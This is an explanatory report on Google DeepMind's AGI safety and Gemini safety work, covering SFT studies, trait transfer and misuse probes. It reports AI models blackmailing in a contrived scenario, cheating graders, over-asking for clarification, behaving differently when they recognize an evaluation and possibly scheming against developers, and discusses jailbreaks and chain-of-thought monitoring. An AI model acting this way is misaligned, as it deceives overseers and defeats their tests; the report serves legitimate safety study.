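Both teams worked on preventing misuse. Gemini Safety did the red teaming and trained models to refuse dangerous requests, and the first author of a paper on making safety training harder to bypass was an intern there in 2024. ASAT excluded specialists in adversarial robustness from the count of its own staff. But misuse had been the main focus of its Frontier Safety branch up to then, and several ASAT researchers supervised outside students on subjects that included preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get around a model's safety training.

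Severity probably decided some of these cases. For biological weapons, Frontier Safety would measure whether Gemini could give dangerous help, and Gemini Safety would train it not to. This division is inferred from what the teams did, and it may not have lasted. The Shallow Review, a later outside survey of AI safety research, lists refusal training and jailbreak robustness under "Mitigations", beside interpretability and other work associated with ASAT. It does not name Gemini Safety, so the entry could reflect a change in responsibilities or just a different way of grouping them.

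Dangerous capability evaluations clearly belonged to ASAT in 2024, even though the team ran them on current Gemini models. They were ASAT's work because the possible harm was severe and they were meant to measure a model rather than improve its answers. Other groups, including the AI responsibility team, later took part in testing, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that outside organizations such as Apollo Research had tested Gemini 3.

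Gemini Safety's work affected these evaluations even where ASAT ran them alone. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may do badly on a test of weapons knowledge even if it could otherwise answer correctly. To measure what the model can do, evaluators need a version without that training or a way to get past the refusals.

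## Whether work on current models helps with future ones

The 2024 case for keeping the AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) apart from Gemini's everyday safety work rested on the assumption that this work would teach researchers little about misalignment. By July 2026 the team had partly changed its mind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains that ASAT used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team had preferred more conceptual approaches that might work even for AI far beyond human ability, but it was now focusing more on "landing things in production", which means getting research into the models and systems that Google runs.

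Even after this change, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in their recruitment post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, that they expected much of the work on current systems not to generalize to the ones that pose significant risks. They also admitted that ASAT's focus on future systems had probably made it late to some valuable opportunities with present ones. These statements are consistent if some work on current models carries over and much of it doesn't, in which case the team's choice of projects matters a great deal.

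### ASAT's three reasons

ASAT thinks current models are probably similar enough to the future systems that could greatly accelerate AI research, so progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of transferring directly. Farquhar and Shah say the team typically targets AI with roughly human "raw intelligence" that speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working fast. Such a system could well be a language model trained in much the same stages as Gemini. ASAT's view is more plausible the sooner these systems arrive, because training methods will have had less time to change.

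ASAT also thinks that the effects of early choices may persist. Shah and Farquhar give the example of the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Models learn from human writing to reason in language that people can read, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of bad intent. If developers train this readability away in one generation of models, it may be hard to recover in the next. One likely reason is that a new model can pick up an old model's habits when developers train it on examples the old model wrote.

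The remaining reason is that near-future Gemini models might themselves do the research that produces their successors. Those models would then need to be well aligned whether or not the methods worked on anything later. This greatly weakens the 2024 argument, which treated current products and dangerous future systems as separate. ASAT presented aligning these near-future models as preparation for the possibility that AI advances very quickly. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that he expected AI's acceleration of its own development to be gradual and take years, and that most AI progress so far had produced better tools for researchers rather than new researchers. That view is compatible with preparing for faster progress in case he is wrong.

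### Deep Alignment

ASAT set up the Deep Alignment research area for these reasons. Its researchers look for projects likely to generalize to future systems, then work closely with "Gemini teams" to put the results into production. They aim to give a model principles that guide it even in situations very unlike its training, since developers cannot write an example for every situation an agent might meet.

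Shah and Farquhar did not name the Gemini teams. Gemini Safety is a plausible partner, since its June 2026 advertisement called for close work with the AGI safety team. The larger Gemini post-training organization is just as plausible, and both may be involved. ASAT also had a direct link to the people who train the model through Shah's manager, Dragan, who had moved from heading safety to co-leading Gemini post-training, as Shah mentioned in the December interview.

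ASAT's interpretability researchers published three informal studies of post-training in June 2026, which Shah and Farquhar list under Deep Alignment.

### Where Gemini's safety behavior comes from

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained without reinforcement learning. The versions without it had gone through only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's own mixture of example answers.

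Some tests covered ordinary safety, such as how often a model refused harmless prompts that looked harmful or gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Others posed ethical dilemmas or pressured the model to break a rule to reach a target. In a programming test, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and an automated grader checked whether it cheated. The researchers also applied automated graders to 50,000 random, anonymized user prompts from AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, but warned that many of the problems the graders flagged were probably false alarms.

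The two kinds of model had very similar results across the tests, though the researchers had expected the later stages to matter more. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. When trying to fix a fault in Gemini's behavior, it therefore makes sense to check the example answers before blaming the reward.

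The researchers did not extend this conclusion to other companies' models, and said it might change for later versions of Gemini. The result also does not show that reinforcement learning can't improve safety. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning might be bad, or that the tests might miss the properties it affects. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which comparing these two kinds of model cannot settle. Reinforcement learning could also matter indirectly, if models already trained with it wrote some of the SFT examples.

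### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes a fault, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show it and delete them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that this works surprisingly poorly, and investigates why using three traits of Gemini:

- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A grader scored the intensity from 0 to 10.
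- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The researchers tested this with 800 requests to summarize documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these traits, and collected four sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers in Olmo's training data, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. Because the prompts were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the "teacher" model that wrote the answers.

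Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini was the teacher, but not when the answers came from the Olmo data. The results with Kimi and GLM supported the same conclusion. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so the transfer was not simple copying. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers changed the prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

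The most useful experiment compared replacing examples with deleting them. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced date confusion. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest eliminated it. But when the researchers deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the confusion barely changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay, and suspect that Gemini blackmails in the scenario because it tends to play along with roles.

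Something in the remaining answers must therefore pass on the trait. Milder examples of it may slip past the filter. Or the model may infer from all its training data what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and the remaining answers still point to one with the trait. The experiments did not decide between these explanations. A third explanation is that traits pass through hidden patterns only between models with the same starting weights, but the experiments counted against it because the teacher and student started from different weights.

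Gemini's developers would do better to replace bad answers with good ones than to just remove them, and they should choose the teacher model carefully. The study is also the best evidence for ASAT's claim about persistence, since it shows a way for one Gemini model to pass its faults to another. The same mechanism could be useful, because once developers have a model that behaves well, perhaps after expensive reinforcement learning, they can use its answers to train the next one. The results are preliminary, and Olmo may have avoided blackmail only because it was not capable enough to identify the opportunity.

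### Teaching good traits with synthetic text

The third study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, describes an attempt to add good behavior to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a short list of traits they wanted and used it to generate two kinds of training text. The first was invented blog posts, emails, research papers and forum threads describing a world in which Gemini has those traits. The researchers trained the model on these in "midtraining", an extra stage between pretraining and SFT. The second was conversations in which the assistant shows the traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assistant's answers with the relevant traits in its instructions, then revised them. The researchers removed those instructions before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the traits without being told to.

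The training conversations were mostly requests for difficult advice, with one question and one answer. The researchers deliberately tested the model on very different situations:

| Test | What the model faced |
|---|---|
| Delusion validation | A simulated therapy client with escalating delusions |
| Constraint violations | An agent's task with strong pressure to break rules |
| Agentic misalignment | Access to email, and a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy |
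| Audit agents | Five rounds of pressure from another model trying to make it violate a trait |

Training on the conversations improved results on all the alignment tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. General ability mostly stayed the same.

In an early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the researchers taught it to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable on its own, but the dataset as a whole contained too many clarifying questions. The researchers then built a tool to find patterns that were too common across a whole dataset. Removing examples that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced such openings from 52% to 41% of the model's answers, and removing examples with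 emotionally validating openings reduced those from 26% to 20%. Neither change made much difference to how often the model confirmed delusions, so a model can pick up habits that a safety score does not reveal.

The researchers spent many weeks on midtraining without positive results, and it often severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could state the desired traits but did not reliably act on them. Because the synthetic conversations did not include tool use, training sometimes made the model worse at using tools, and in a test this incompetence could look like a principled refusal. Mixing in the ordinary SFT data helped. A team using this method therefore has to check the dataset as a whole, test long conversations as well as single answers, and measure ordinary abilities alongside safety.

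### Why implementation became the bottleneck

These side effects are examples of the problem Shah had described to Wiblin six months earlier: Gemini's hundred or so requirements all depend on one set of weights, so improving one can damage others. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. If a safety change had an independent 1% chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, the chance that it would damage at least one would be

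1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% figure is invented and real requirements are not independent, but having many requirements is a problem even when each risk is small. Someone has to test for the damage, find its cause and repair it without losing the safety improvement.

This is why Shah thinks Google DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, even though many more would help. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He thinks companies do care, but a busy team is much more likely to adopt a proposal that sets out exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else. ASAT itself was no longer short of ideas. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and more software engineering relative to machine learning research. Research skill still mattered, particularly for designing tests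 that could show whether a change had worked.

A safeguard outside the weights avoids part of this problem. In early 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues) described research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Refusal training is not robust enough to stop determined attackers, and having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost. A probe is a small program that checks the activations Gemini already computes as it processes a prompt for signs of misuse, so it adds very little computation.

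Earlier probes became unreliable when prompts were much longer than those they had been trained on. Kramár and colleagues made probes more reliable on long prompts with new designs and more varied training data. Their best probes performed about as well as checks by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and one was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. Using a probe first and sending only the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margin of error was wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting, so they are only one layer of protection.

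The research informed probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Deploying them was complicated, even though it didn't change the model's weights, because it affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting that work started well before the company needed it.

Practical tests also changed ASAT's research. Sparse autoencoders, one of the team's main research areas in 2024, gave mostly negative results when researchers tried to use them for other tasks, and the team moved most of its interpretability effort elsewhere. This supports 4gate's 2024 argument that the team needed quicker feedback from practice.

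### Whether good behavior will carry over

All of this work could succeed on Gemini and still do little to help with a much more capable model. People can check most of what current models do, so training can reward good behavior fairly accurately. When a model's work becomes too complicated for people to judge, the same training may reward answers that only look good. A very capable model with bad aims might also recognize tests and behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm. Shah accepts much of this, and told Wiblin that success in aligning current systems isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

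He replies that researchers don't have to make the whole jump at once. He expects AI's abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so problems such as supervising a more capable system should appear in weaker forms first, and researchers can work on them early. Deep Alignment aims at the roughly human-level systems in between, which could help align their successors if it succeeds. ASAT continues to work on amplified oversight for AI that people cannot supervise unaided, and is developing control measures meant to limit the damage a model can do even if its alignment fails.

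This is a good reason to work on current models, but it is much less reassuring about superintelligence. Nobody can safely test in advance what happens when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, and Shah concedes that this step carries some risk, because methods developed before it have to keep working after it.

The experiments support a more modest kind of transfer. The synthetic text study shows that traits taught through simple advice can improve a model's behavior in long conversations and when it acts as an agent. The filtering study shows that traits can pass between models, but it tracked only faults and did not test whether good principles survive several generations.

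There is also evidence that good behavior can be fragile. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a closely related midtraining method, further SFT on harmless data could erase the alignment behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who checked only abilities after a routine update would not notice the change in behavior.

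OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a larger test of whether such effects last. The researchers trained one model on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved well, a second on the same number in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three models were about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training.

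On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the difference between the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI mostly disappeared. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly, and on one benchmark the model trained on the bad documents did better than the one trained on the good ones. OpenAI had tried only one kind of document and remained hopeful about others.

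These results don't contradict Google DeepMind's, because its most reliable gains came from example conversations, which OpenAI did not test. But Google DeepMind's researchers worked with SFT-only models, so they did not show that the new traits would survive reinforcement learning. The similarity between SFT-only and production Gemini gives some reason to expect they would. The direct test would be to put the improved model through the rest of Gemini's training and measure it again.

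No such experiment can show how a system far more capable than its testers would behave, and even current models are hard to test. ASAT found a case in which Gemini behaved worse when it recognized an evaluation, apparently because it treated the exercise as a test of strategy. The team has since based tests on real uses of Gemini to make them harder to recognize. Shah and Farquhar think these tests might catch an early model that schemes against its developers, but probably not a very competent one.
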